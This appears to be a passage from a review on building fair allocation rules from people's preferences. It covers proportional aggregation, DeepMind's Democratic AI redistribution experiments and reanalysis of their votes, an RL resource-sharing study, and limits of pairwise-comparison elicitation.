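A group might want its share of influence over each batch of candidates, not just in the long run. Suppose a batch contains three organisations, A, B and C, and B lies between A and C on every feature. Two thirds of the voters rank them A, B, C and the other third C, B, A. There are three pairs, so the larger group should get its way on two and the smaller on one. The ranking A, C, B does this, because it places A above both B and C, as the larger group prefers, and C above B, as the smaller group prefers.

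No fixed list of weights can produce that ranking. A weighted score always places B between A and C, so the result is A, B, C or C, B, A, and either one disagrees with one of the groups on all three pairs. Batches close to this one will sometimes occur. Other batches can't make up for them, because when two groups disagree on every pair, one can get more than its share only if the other gets less. Baharav and colleagues use this argument to prove that no fixed set of weights can guarantee proportionality batch by batch, whichever method produced the weights.

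The shortfall shrinks as batches grow, because candidates rarely line up like this in a large batch. For groups of 60% and 40%, the proof limits the average shortfall to at most 66% of a group's entitlement with 10 candidates and 21% with 100. In the experiments, the two versions of the standard usually converged much faster.

A rule without fixed weights can do better. Proportional Sequential Borda, which Patrick Lederer proposed in 2025, puts the Borda winner in first place, then reduces each voter's influence according to how much they contributed to that win, and repeats this for every later place. It gives each group its share of pairs in every batch, rounded down. However, it needs every voter's vector each time it runs, and the public can't check it against a list of weights.

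### Three sets of real voters

Baharav and colleagues tested these rules on vectors estimated from 19 participants in the food study, 404 people who compared kidney patients, and the Moral Machine. They report how many times over each rule meets the entitlement of its least satisfied voter. Dividing these figures by the number of voters gives the share of pairs on which that voter agrees with the rule:

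| Data | Entitlement | Arithmetic mean | Angular mean | Borda count | Sequential Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, 7 features | 5.3% | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Kidney, 8 features | 0.25% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Moral Machine, 24 features | 0.7% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Food, 2 features | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Kidney, 2 features | 0.25% | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% | 19% |
| Moral Machine, 2 features | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3% | 22% |

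With all the features included, the choice of rule made practically no difference. The arithmetic and angular means were never more than about 1 degree apart, while the average angle between two voters was 21 degrees in the Moral Machine data, 57 in the kidney data and 62 in the food data. The Moral Machine figure probably understates real disagreement, because each of its 137 "voters" is a country whose residents' answers the researchers had pooled.

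To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that made the voters' angles vary most. For kidney allocation, these were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The arithmetic mean then fell below the standard in two of the three datasets, while the angular mean met it in all three. When the researchers also selected small samples of sharply divided voters, the Borda count often fell below the standard too. Using the angular mean can therefore make a difference, but the researchers had to construct the conditions in which it did. When they repeated the two-feature test with random voting weights, the arithmetic mean beat the angular mean on the Moral Machine data, judged by the long-run standard.

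The table also shows that the standard is easy to meet when each voter counts as a separate group. Tossing a coin for every pair would agree with each voter half the time. Every rule in the full kidney data achieves more than 100 times the entitlement, yet agrees with the least satisfied voter less often than a coin toss would. The guarantee also applies only to people with exactly the same vector. If 120 of the 404 kidney respondents held nearly the same view, the theorem would guarantee each of them agreement on only 0.25% of the pairs, rather than the 30% that matches their share of respondents.

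### The shape of the data

The proof requires spherically symmetric data, meaning that candidates are equally likely to differ in any direction once their features are on a common scale. Percentiles of unrelated features don't quite have this property, although Baharav and colleagues suggest they do. Percentiles of two unrelated features fill a square evenly, and a square looks different when rotated 45 degrees. Unrelated features that follow bell curves of equal width do qualify. Many real features don't, because they are correlated, as a neighbourhood's poverty rate is with its median income.

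The guarantee can easily fail when some features vary more than others. Suppose both features in the food example follow bell curves, but organisations differ five times as much in size as in poverty. Most disputes then depend on size, and the angular mean's agreement with the minority drops from 43% to 16%. In this case, the designer can fix the problem by rescaling the features to the same spread and removing any correlation between them before computing the mean.

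Baharav and colleagues also tried stretched data in their two-feature experiments, and the angular mean still met the standard. This is reassuring for electorates of many voters, each with a tiny entitlement, but two large and strongly opposed camps are a harder test.

### Sharing out a sequence of decisions

Proportionality is easier to achieve if the rule can take past decisions into account. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) studies a series of decisions in which voters approve one or more options in each. If 51% of the voters always agree and the most popular option always wins, the other 49% may never get anything. Chandak and colleagues want a group of 20% that agrees in every round to be satisfied with at least 20% of the decisions. If a group of that size agrees in only half the rounds, it should be satisfied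 with at least 10%.

One of their rules, Sequential Phragmén, comes from a method that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. Each decision creates a "load" of 1, which the rule divides among the voters who approve the winner. The next decision goes to the option whose supporters would then have the lowest load. Suppose three voters always want the food to go to a pantry and two always want it to go to a shelter. In the first round, each supporter would have a load of 1/3 if the pantry won and 1/2 if the shelter won, so the pantry wins. In the second, the load on each pantry supporter would rise to 2/3, so the shelter wins at 1/2. The pantry wins the third round, the fourth is a tie, and whichever option loses the tiebreak wins the fifth. After five rounds, the pantry has won three times and the shelter twice.

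Chandak and colleagues also adapt two other rules, which offer stronger guarantees to some groups but need more information. The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget to spend on decisions and requires the number of decisions in advance. Proportional Approval Voting needs everyone's preferences for all the decisions before it makes the first. Food donations arrive one at a time, so only Sequential Phragmén can allocate them without a forecast. However, it counts a group as satisfied whenever at least one member approves the result, so individual members may be satisfied less often than the group's share implies.

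All these guarantees apply to any set of voters who agree on an option, even if nobody identified them as a group beforehand. They would cover the 120 similar kidney respondents whenever those respondents approved the same patient. Chandak and colleagues also had models of different countries vote on Moral Machine dilemmas and compared the results with those of one model trained on answers from all the countries. The proportional rules satisfied voters much more equally than the single model did, unless the voters already had very similar preferences. This agrees with Baharav and colleagues' finding that the method matters only when people disagree.

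The drawback is inconsistency. Sequential Phragmén can choose a pantry over a shelter on Monday and the same shelter over the same pantry on Tuesday, because of unrelated decisions made in between. People may welcome this as taking turns when the method allocates bread deliveries. A patient has a stronger complaint if a kidney goes to someone with an identical record because it was another group of voters' turn to get their way.

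### When some decisions matter more

All these measures give every pair or decision equal weight. A group could therefore win its 40% on pairs it finds nearly equal and lose all the pairs it cares about. Suppose instead that the gap between two candidates' scores measures how much a voter cares which one wins. The table shows the effect of this assumption for the same two food camps, 170 degrees apart. A gain of 1 means the group does as well as if its own vector decided everything, 0 means it does as well as it would with coin tosses, and −1 is the worst possible result.

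| Rule | Pairs agreed, majority / minority | Gain, majority / minority | Average gain per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% / 16% | 0.95 / −0.88 | 0.22 |
| Angular mean | 62% / 43% | 0.37 / −0.21 | 0.14 |
| Random voter in each case | 62% / 43% | 0.21 / −0.19 | 0.05 |

The arithmetic mean now has the best average of any fixed vector. Baharav and colleagues acknowledge work that defends the arithmetic mean on similar grounds when the size of the scores matters. The angular mean agrees with each group as often as the lottery does, but the majority does much better under the angular mean because the angular mean's mistakes fall more often on pairs that the majority considers close. Counting pairs would not have shown this difference. Whether a minority should get its share at the expense of the average is a moral question that can't be settled with these figures.

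Agreement on pairs is also a poor measure when only one candidate receives the resource. If 300 organisations are eligible for a delivery, the ranking contains 44,850 pairs, but only the top-ranked organisation gets the food. In the example, the angular mean would usually send it to an organisation in a very poor area, whatever its size. The minority could agree with 43% of the pairs even though its first choice would almost never win. Under the lottery, its first choice would win at least 40% of the time.

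Designers can correct for some differences in how important decisions are. Under Sequential Phragmén, a delivery of 500 pounds could create five times the load of one of 100 pounds, so a group that won the large delivery would wait longer for its next turn. Weighing decisions by how much each voter cares about them is much harder. Arrow doubted that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate.

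## Can an AI find a redistribution rule that people vote for?

The methods described so far build a rule from people's answers about individual cases. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind instead let people play under complete allocation rules and vote for the one they preferred, and had software search for the rule that would win the most votes. They tested this on the old political question of how people should share wealth they create together.

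Democratic AI relies on simulated voters only while the software searches for a rule, and these voters don't represent particular people. Real people then play under the finished rule and vote on it, and only their votes count toward the final result. In WeBuildAI, by contrast, each model voted on real donations on behalf of a particular person.

### The investment game

Each game has four players and ten rounds. In every round, each player receives some coins, called an endowment, and decides how many to put into a common fund. The game multiplies the fund by 1.6, and an allocation rule divides it among the players, who also keep whatever they did not contribute. One player receives 10 coins, and the other three each receive the same amount, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group. The game assigns these endowments at random and keeps them the same in every round. At the end,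 players exchange their coins for real money.

Koster and colleagues compared three existing rules. The "strict egalitarian" rule gives everyone an equal share of the fund. The "libertarian" rule pays each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The "liberal egalitarian" rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment that each player gave, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 earns twice as much as one who gives 5 out of 10.

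Suppose the endowments are 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins. The rich player contributes 5 coins and the poor players contribute all they have, so the fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player gave. These fractions are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 3.5, so each poor player receives 17.6 / 3.5, or about 5.0 coins, and the rich player receives about 2.5.

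| Rule | Payout to the rich player | Payout to each poor player | Rich player's total | Rich player's total if they give nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

The last two columns show why the rule affects how much there is to share. Under equal shares, a coin in the fund returns only 0.4 coins to the player who gave it, so each player does better by letting the others contribute. The libertarian rule removes this incentive but preserves the original inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule favors poor players who contribute, but the rich player in this example would be better off giving nothing.

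People responded much as these figures suggest. In an experiment with 756 players, contributions fell over time under equal shares and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poor players quickly learned to contribute, while the rich player's contributions stayed flat. A rule can therefore lose votes by letting the fund collapse, by leaving people very unequal, or by taking so much from the rich player that they stop contributing.

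### Searching with simulated votes

Testing every candidate rule on people would have taken too long, since one session lasts 20 to 30 minutes, so Koster and colleagues used records from about 4,000 people in pilot games to train neural networks that imitate human players. Each network predicts how many coins one player will contribute next, using the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players and a memory of earlier rounds.

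The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their relative payout, meaning what they received from the fund divided by their own endowment. The researchers therefore set the probability that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B at

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 · (R_A − R_B)))

where R is the player's relative payout under each rule, added up over the rounds. If the game consisted only of the round above, a poor player's R would be 2.2 under equal shares and about 2.5 under the liberal egalitarian rule, so they would vote for the latter with a probability of 61%. The rich player's R would be 0.44 and 0.25, which gives a probability of 43%.

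The rule was another neural network. In each round, it took in the four players' endowments, their contributions, and the fraction of their endowment that each gave, and it output four shares of the fund that added up to 1. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a program's behaviour to raise a numerical reward, in this case the expected number of simulated votes. Training took 10,000 steps and about 10 million simulated games. At each step, the program simulated 512 games under the current version of the rule and 512 under a rival, predicted how everyone would vote, and adjusted the network's weights slightly to win more votes.

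The researchers chose the rival through a simulated tournament among the three existing rules and many mixtures of them. The liberal egalitarian rule won, so the AI trained against it.

The voting formula shaped which rules the AI could find. One extra coin raises R by 0.5 for a player with an endowment of 2, but by only 0.1 for a player with 10, and there are three poor players to one rich one. Favouring the poor players is therefore an effective way to maximise votes, as long as the rich player keeps contributing. The formula also ignores the coins that players keep. A rich player who contributes 5 coins and gets 8 back ends the round with 13, while one who contributes all 10 and gets 8 back ends with 8, yet both have the same R. Since the fund pays out everything it holds, the simplest way to raise everybody's R is to get players to contribute more.

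### The rule it found

The AI's rule broadly follows the liberal egalitarian one, paying people according to the share of their endowment that they give. The main difference is that players who give less than about half of their endowment get almost nothing back. Koster and colleagues point out that this combination of compensating people for a poor start and penalizing those who don't contribute does not belong to any one school of political thought.

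The researchers deliberately gave the network no memory, so its decision depends only on the current round and it keeps no record of anyone's past behaviour. This made the rule simple enough to draw as a single chart showing how the rich player's share of the fund depends on what the rich and poor players give. The drawback is that a player who has been generous for nine rounds and gives nothing in the tenth gets the same treatment as somebody who never gave anything.

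### The elections

New groups of four then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in random order. Afterward, they voted for the rule they wanted to play under again for more money.

| Rival | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 62.4% |

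The percentages are shares of individual votes, not of groups won, although Koster and colleagues describe these as majority elections. The rule for a group's final rounds was also drawn at random in proportion to the group's votes, rather than chosen by majority. If three of the four players voted for a rule, the group had a 75% chance of playing under it. This is the random dictatorship described earlier, and here too nobody can gain by voting for the rule they like less.

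The fourth contest tested whether the AI needed human data. The researchers trained a second AI with simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings, though these players still voted by the formula based on human votes. When endowments were unequal, the resulting rule paid mainly the poor players. Rich human players soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poor players. With equal endowments, the two AI rules did about equally well. Imitating people therefore seems to matter mostly when some players have a reason to stop contributing.

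For the last contest, the researchers recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Players received endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4 and did not know which referee was human. The AI beat the human referees, who responded less to contributions. They were more reluctant to give the rich player a low payout, and they gave poor players too little for contributing a large part of their endowments. Koster and colleagues consider the referees a strong comparison because they brought a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. But the referees practised on only three full simulated games and a short refresher, so the AI might not beat an experienced designer.

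### How strong was the win over the closest rival?

The liberal egalitarian rule is the most important comparison because a designer could adopt it without any AI. The published paper reports that the AI's rule won 951 of 1,744 votes against it, or 54.5%, but this percentage may be slightly too high. The preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), breaks these votes down by endowment, and its figures add up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%. Only the larger total fits the 4,776 participants that the published paper reports for its first three experiments.

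The breakdown matters more than the total. The preprint also gives the share of votes that the simulated voters predicted:

| Endowments | Predicted votes for the AI's rule | Real votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 51.3% | 43.5% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 51.6% | 58.2% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 51.5% | 51.1% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 51.9% | 64.5% |

The AI's rule did best when everyone had the same endowment, so there was no inequality to correct. The liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical then, because giving a larger share of an equal endowment just means giving more coins. When endowments were unequal, the AI's rule received 711 of 1,396 votes (50.9%), practically tying with a rule that already existed.

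For the two most unequal conditions together, the published paper reports 47.4% and concludes that there was no reliable difference. However, it used a one-tailed test, which can show that the AI's rule did better but not that it did worse. With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, 56.5% of players preferred the liberal egalitarian rule. That may well be more than chance, although the four members of a group share the same experience, so the 372 votes carry less information than 372 independent votes would. The preprint notes that the liberal egalitarian rule was the best available in this condition according to the simulations.

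The AI's rule still clearly beat equal shares and the libertarian rule for every set of endowments. But the simulated voters were a rough guide to real ones. They predicted that the AI's rule would narrowly beat its closest rival in every case, while real players ranged from clearly preferring the AI's rule to probably preferring the rival, depending on the endowments.

### What the votes measured

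During training, the AI received only predicted votes, which depended only on how much each voter got from the fund. It never received any information about anyone's fairness preferences, so its rule doesn't show what people consider fair. If the players had held completely different views of fairness but had contributed in the same way, the AI would have found the same rule.

The votes of real players are more informative, because they could reflect anything the players cared about. Koster and colleagues first looked at which features of the two games predicted a person's vote. Relative payout predicted votes in the contests against all three baselines and against the rule trained on rational players. The absolute number of coins a player received also predicted votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. The group's total contribution did not significantly predict votes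 in any contest, and models that included inequality or other players' payouts fitted the votes less well.

After players voted, the researchers also asked them seven questions, such as which referee was fairer, which would help the majority, and which would lead to "you individually doing better". The answer to the last question was by far the best predictor of votes. Answers about fairness also predicted votes, but players may have given those answers to justify the vote they had just cast. Koster and colleagues conclude in the preprint that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested".

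In the contests against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the AI's rule got more votes than payouts and contributions could explain, which is some evidence that something else about it appealed to people. That might have been its fairness or its predictability, since players said it was easier to predict than some of its rivals.

The design makes it hard to separate self-interest from views about inequality. That requires votes from the same person in different positions, and each player kept the same endowment for the whole session. Every group with unequal endowments also had three poor players and one rich one. Suppose a group instead had three rich players, each with 10 coins, who contributed 5 each, and one poor player with 2 coins, who contributed them all. Each rich player would get 8 coins under the libertarian rule and 5.4 under the liberal egalitarian one. If payouts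 drive votes, the libertarian rule would probably win in that group.

The study therefore supports the narrower claim that an AI can find a rule that people with a stake in the outcome choose over each of several well-known alternatives after trying both. A designer may want exactly that for some purposes, such as dividing the proceeds of a club that members can leave. But popularity among those who gain would be a poor guide for allocating donor kidneys.

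### Learning how people vote

An obvious improvement is to learn the voting model from real votes instead of assuming that payouts decide votes. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) did this for the same game in *HCMD-zero*, recruiting 1,656 people in 414 groups of four at a total cost of about $40,000. Their model predicts a vote from 120 numbers: the endowment, contribution and payout of all four players in each of the ten rounds. It can learn that a player cares about what others receive. However, it only adds these numbers up with different weights, so it can't represent a dislike of large gaps, because that dislike depends on who is ahead of whom.

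The procedure also doesn't need an existing rule as an opponent. Each group played two games under the same rule and voted for the one they preferred, so the games differed only in how people happened to play. The researchers trained their models on these votes, used the models to improve the rule through simulated elections against copies of itself, and then tested the new version on new people. They repeated this seven times. The final rule beat a strong baseline, and its regions of reward and punishment became clearer over the rounds of training.

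The original method trains networks to imitate people using games played under old rules, but designers need the networks to predict behaviour under a new one. *HCMD-zero* avoids this problem by collecting fresh data each time the rule changes. Its votes are harder to interpret, however, because a player who votes for the first of two games played under the same rule may just have had more generous partners in that game. The method assumes that a rule can bring about whatever made one game more pleasant than the other.

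Learning from votes does not reveal people's motives either. Balaguer and colleagues write that it is unclear whether people vote only to maximise their own earnings or also out of principles such as fairness. Their method counts any vote as a success whatever the motive, which is a strength for winning elections but a weakness for finding out what people think is fair.

A later review, *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), adds that people may try to manipulate the process if they know an AI will learn from their behaviour. For example, a group of rich players could refuse to contribute during data collection so that the AI learns to treat them gently. The lottery in the original study gives players a reason to vote honestly within a single game, but it doesn't prevent this kind of manipulation. The review also describes a version whose simulated players learn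 to respond to each rule instead of imitating recorded people. The resulting rule encouraged contributions among real players too. This result qualifies the finding that human data are crucial, although encouraging contributions is a different goal from winning votes.

### The researchers' own cautions

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained to win votes may favour the many at the expense of the few. They consider this less acute in their game because poor players outnumber rich ones, as in real societies, so the majority is also the disadvantaged group. That is true of income, but it doesn't help a disadvantaged minority, such as patients with a rare blood type. The researchers suggest adding protections for minorities to the AI's objective, much as many countries write them into law. Somebody would then have to decide whom to protect and how strongly, since this can't be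 learned from the votes.

They also state that their results do not support "AI government", in which software makes policy without human intervention. They present Democratic AI as a research method for proposing policies that elected representatives could then adopt or reject. In the preprint, they point out that people remain involved at several stages, including the choice of rival rules. This choice matters because a rule that beats three weak rivals may lose to a fourth that nobody tested.

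Tacchetti and colleagues repeat in 2025 that such systems are not ready for real-world use, especially for sensitive matters like redistributing wealth. They also call training on votes "only a limited version of democracy", since it leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership. In the game, players could not talk to each other, propose their own rules or amend the ones on offer.

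It is also unclear whether the result would hold if people knew more about what they were voting on. Players learned each rule by playing under it, without a description, and did not know that an AI had designed one of them. Koster and colleagues leave open whether either kind of information would change the votes. If they read a description first, people might reject a rule that gives them almost nothing for contributing 40% of their endowment, even if they would have voted for it after playing ten rounds.

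### When the goal is total return

In a follow-up study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), the team trained an AI to maximise the total amount that players took home, rather than to win their votes. The researchers chose this goal themselves, but they then asked players what they thought of the result.

In the game, four players share a pool that can be depleted, like a fishery. The pool starts with 200 units. In each round, the allocation rule divides units among the players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. Whatever they return grows by 40%, but the pool cannot hold more than 200 units. If everyone keeps 29% of what they receive, the pool lasts indefinitely. The game ends if the pool runs out.

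Two simple rules fail in opposite ways. If every player is offered the same amount, players can keep everything and rely on the others to return some, and only 5% of these games lasted all 40 rounds. Making offers proportional to what each player returned in the previous round discourages this, but a player who returns nothing once gets no further offers and so can never return anything again. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none with all four players still taking part. Under an even mixture of the two rules, 30% of games kept all four players and the rest collapsed.

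The AI's rule lasted in 65% of games, more than half of them with all four players. Players earned about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and their earnings were considerably more equal. When the pool was low, the AI often stopped making offers to players who returned little. It typically excluded them for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer. When the pool was nearly full, the AI shared more equally.

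The network was still hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simple formula that imitates its main feature. Each offer mixes an equal share of the pool with a share proportional to past returns. The weight on the equal share is

w = (R / 200)^22

where R is the current size of the pool. With a full pool, w is 1 and everyone gets the same. At 190 units, w is about 0.32, so a player who returned nothing in the previous round still receives about 15 units. At 150 units, w is about 0.002 and the same player receives practically nothing. The high exponent matters because a player who returns to the game needs a large enough offer to contribute properly again.

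In the next experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the AI's rule, and their earnings were more equal. The researchers then trained a new AI on the additional data and compared it with the formula, with 80 groups playing under each. Total earnings were somewhat higher under the new AI, but the formula again produced more equal earnings. Players also rated the formula as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

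So the rule that created the most wealth was not the one people liked best. People may value fairness above money, but there are other possible explanations. Most players may not have earned more under that rule, since its earnings were less equal. Players also received less information about the AI than about the formula. They were told how the formula treated them when the pool was full or low, but only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible, in a message the researchers call intentionally less informative. Being told how a rule works makes it easier to understand and may make it seem fairer.

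According to the preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), "more popular" here refers to questionnaire ratings. Each group played under one rule and then rated eight statements, such as "The manager's policy was fair", on a five-point scale. Unlike players in the 2022 study, nobody tried both rules and voted between them. A vote after equally detailed explanations of both rules would better test whether people prefer the formula itself.

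The study nevertheless offers a useful way to work with such systems. The AI searched a huge range of possible rules, people worked out why its rule succeeded, and the result was one line of mathematics that a committee could debate and change. Koster and colleagues warn that the findings come from a simplified game with participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, and may not apply to other groups or more complex settings.

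### Extensions in 2026

Two studies from 2026 explore related games, though neither repeats the 2022 elections. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) models a network of common pools, some of which serve many more players than others. It reports the same two dangers, that equal allocation can weaken the incentive to contribute and that proportional allocation can make an early advantage permanent. In its networks, resources were less concentrated when there was more redistribution around the best-connected pools. These are simulations, so they show what could happen if people behave like the model.

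The other study, *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation* (2026), lets people vote on redistribution directly, without an AI designer. In this preregistered experiment, groups of five played 25 rounds of a similar investment game.

In *Participation Costs Narrow Democratic Cooperation*, voting was free in some groups and cost 1 or 3 of the 10 units that players received each round in others. Another set of groups shared the fund equally without a vote. The paper concludes that voting costs narrow the cooperation that voting supports.

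In the 2022 study, voting was free and part of the session, so nearly everyone's preferences counted. Outside the laboratory, voting takes time, and people with the least time to spare may not vote. An AI trained to win votes would then learn to satisfy the preferences of those who do.

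## What do choices between single cases leave out?

The players of the investment game experienced a whole rule before they voted on it. Someone who chooses between two patients or two charities sees only one case and learns nothing about how a rule would treat the others, yet designers use such choices to build a rule for every case. Flanigan and Si examine how inferring a rule from single choices can go wrong, using a mathematical model of one person who holds several views of fairness at once.

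In their model, a person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible, protecting family members, or making sure everybody gets something. Each priority ranks whole allocation rules from best to worst. Each also has a weight, and the weights add up to 1.

To answer a question about a single case, a person has to work out what each priority implies for it. They picture a complete rule, change only its decision in this case, and check which version better satisfies the priority. For some priorities, the answer is the same whatever the rule's other decisions are. For example, someone who wants to save the most people prefers to save the larger group in every case. With an inseparable priority, the answer changes depending on the rule's other decisions, so nobody can apply it to one case alone.

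### Two deliveries and two shelters

Suppose two food deliveries arrive separately, and two equally deserving shelters, A and B, could use either one. An egalitarian wants each shelter to get one delivery. She rates the four possible rules like this:

| First delivery | Second delivery | Egalitarian's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | 0 |

Suppose a woman wants two shelters, A and B, to get one delivery each. A researcher asks her which shelter should get the first delivery. If the second goes to B, giving the first to A instead of B raises her rating from 0 to 1. If the second goes to A, giving the first to A lowers her rating from 1 to 0. The question doesn't mention the second delivery, so her reasons for A and for B cancel out. The same happens when the researcher asks about the second delivery. However often the researcher repeats these questions,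 her answers will never show that she wants the shelters to get one each.

The mistake becomes serious if she also has a weaker priority that does affect her answers. Suppose her brother runs shelter A, and she puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. Equality cancels out of every answer, leaving only her slight preference for A, so a standard model would send both deliveries to A. By her own weights, that rule is worth 0.10, an even split is worth 0.95, and the worst possible rule, sending both deliveries to B, is worth 0.

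The only difference between her answers and those of somebody who cares only about family is that hers are less consistent. With the amount of randomness that Flanigan and Si assume in their simulations, she would choose A about 62% of the time, and the other person would choose it 99% of the time. A researcher who doesn't know how carefully she answers can't tell whether her preference is weak or her answers are careless. Flanigan and Si prove that better statistical methods won't help, because her answers are compatible with any weight on equality from zero to just under 1.

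The reasons cancel exactly only when the case is balanced. In other cases, an inseparable priority affects the answers, but fitting a standard model to them gives the wrong rule. Suppose shelter A houses 55 of every 100 people, and a voter wants it to get 55% of the food. She scores a rule by adding up the squared gaps between each shelter's actual and ideal share and making the total negative. With two deliveries, one to each shelter scores −0.005, both to A scores −0.405, and both to B scores −0.605. Giving the first delivery to A therefore gains 0.6 if B gets the second, and loses 0.4 if A does. If she gives the two possibilities equal weight, she leans towards A by 0.1. She leans the same way on the second delivery, so the model again gives A everything, even though she wanted it to get only 55%.

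These results depend on what people assume about how the other cases are decided. The model assumes that they treat every possible rule for those cases alike, but real respondents probably have expectations about which rule applies. An egalitarian who suspects that B usually loses out might choose B every time. The software would then learn to favour B, and would keep doing so long after A had become the neglected shelter.

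Flanigan and Si prove what can happen when people have such priorities, but do not measure how common these priorities are. The hotel experiment by Gates and colleagues suggests that they are common, because participants who served the same guests repeatedly seemed to judge fairness across all rounds together.

### Which principles comparisons miss

Choices between single cases are especially likely to miss egalitarian and proportional principles. Egalitarianism here means that nobody should receive too little in the long run. Applying it to one case requires knowing who is worst off, which depends on all the other decisions. Flanigan and Si prove that this dependence on other decisions (inseparability) holds for every question if there are at least three recipients, any two of them may compete for any good, and each benefits only from what they receive themselves. Proportionality has the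 same problem because a group's share is a total over many cases.

Equal treatment requires consistency between related cases. Suppose two patients are identical except for their race, and each competes with the same third patient in a separate case. Someone who believes in equal treatment wants the third patient to win both cases or lose both. If they see only one of the cases, that belief gives them no reason to prefer either patient in it.

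Priorities such as helping the youngest patient or the nearest charity are separable, meaning that a voter can apply them to each case on its own. Greatest total benefit is also separable, unless the good that one delivery does depends on earlier deliveries, as when yesterday's delivery filled a shelter's freezer. Priorities based on need may or may not be separable. A voter who wants food to go to the poorer of two neighbourhoods can answer case by case, but giving food in proportion to the number of poor people depends on how much each neighbourhood receives across all deliveries.

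### Conflict and indifference

Even a person whose priorities are all separable may have no clear answer. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted reasons for each option separately. If the total on both sides is too small, the person is indifferent. If the total is large but the two sides are close, the person is in conflict. Suppose somebody is indifferent when the total is below 0.25, and in conflict when the gap is less than a quarter of the total:

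| Reasons for A | Reasons for B | Total | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Prefers A |
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.02 | Conflict |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.02 | Indifference |

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap, so it treats the last two rows the same, even though the conflicted person may find the choice agonising and the indifferent person hardly cares.

Interviews about kidney allocation suggest that hesitation is common. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Vijay Keswani and colleagues had 20 people talk through three comparisons each. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts, by hand and with a language model, for signs of indecision such as hedging, going back and forth, or discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 of the 20 transcripts, and eight transcripts had signs on two or more comparisons.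 One participant, who had to choose between a patient with a dependent who would gain ten years and a patient without dependents who would gain twenty, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." But people who think aloud often hedge even when they know what they prefer, so these counts probably overstate how often people are undecided.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how people answer when a survey does not force them to choose. They gave two groups 15 comparisons between kidney patients. The 60 people in one group had to choose a patient, while the 62 in the other could also choose to "flip a coin". The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers, or about 30%.

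The more popular patient in each pair received 83% of the votes in the group that had to choose. In the group that could choose a coin flip, the figure was 77% when each coin flip counted as half a vote for each patient, and 89% when coin flips were left out. Splitting the coin flips evenly should have reproduced the 83% if undecided people choose at random when they have to answer. The statistical test treats all 15 answers from one person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If the two groups held the same views, the people who would have flipped a coin chose the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose, so a forced answer carries some information about which way an undecided person leans.

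That information can mislead if the preference is trivial. In studies by McElfresh and colleagues, respondents overwhelmingly gave the kidney to a patient who had three drinks a week over an otherwise identical one who had four. When respondents could flip a coin instead, most did. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to the forced choices would exaggerate the difference, as in the earlier example of a patient who had waited one day longer.

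### What forced answers cost

Flanigan and Si simulated how forced answers can distort estimates of people's preferences. They created 40 imaginary people, each with randomly drawn weights on five features, and used software to estimate the weights from pairwise comparisons. The software picked the questions expected to be most informative and applied the Bradley-Terry model to everyone's answers. The imaginary people followed that model when they had a clear preference, but answered in one of three other ways when they were conflicted or indifferent.

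| How undecided people answer | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow their most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Choose the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

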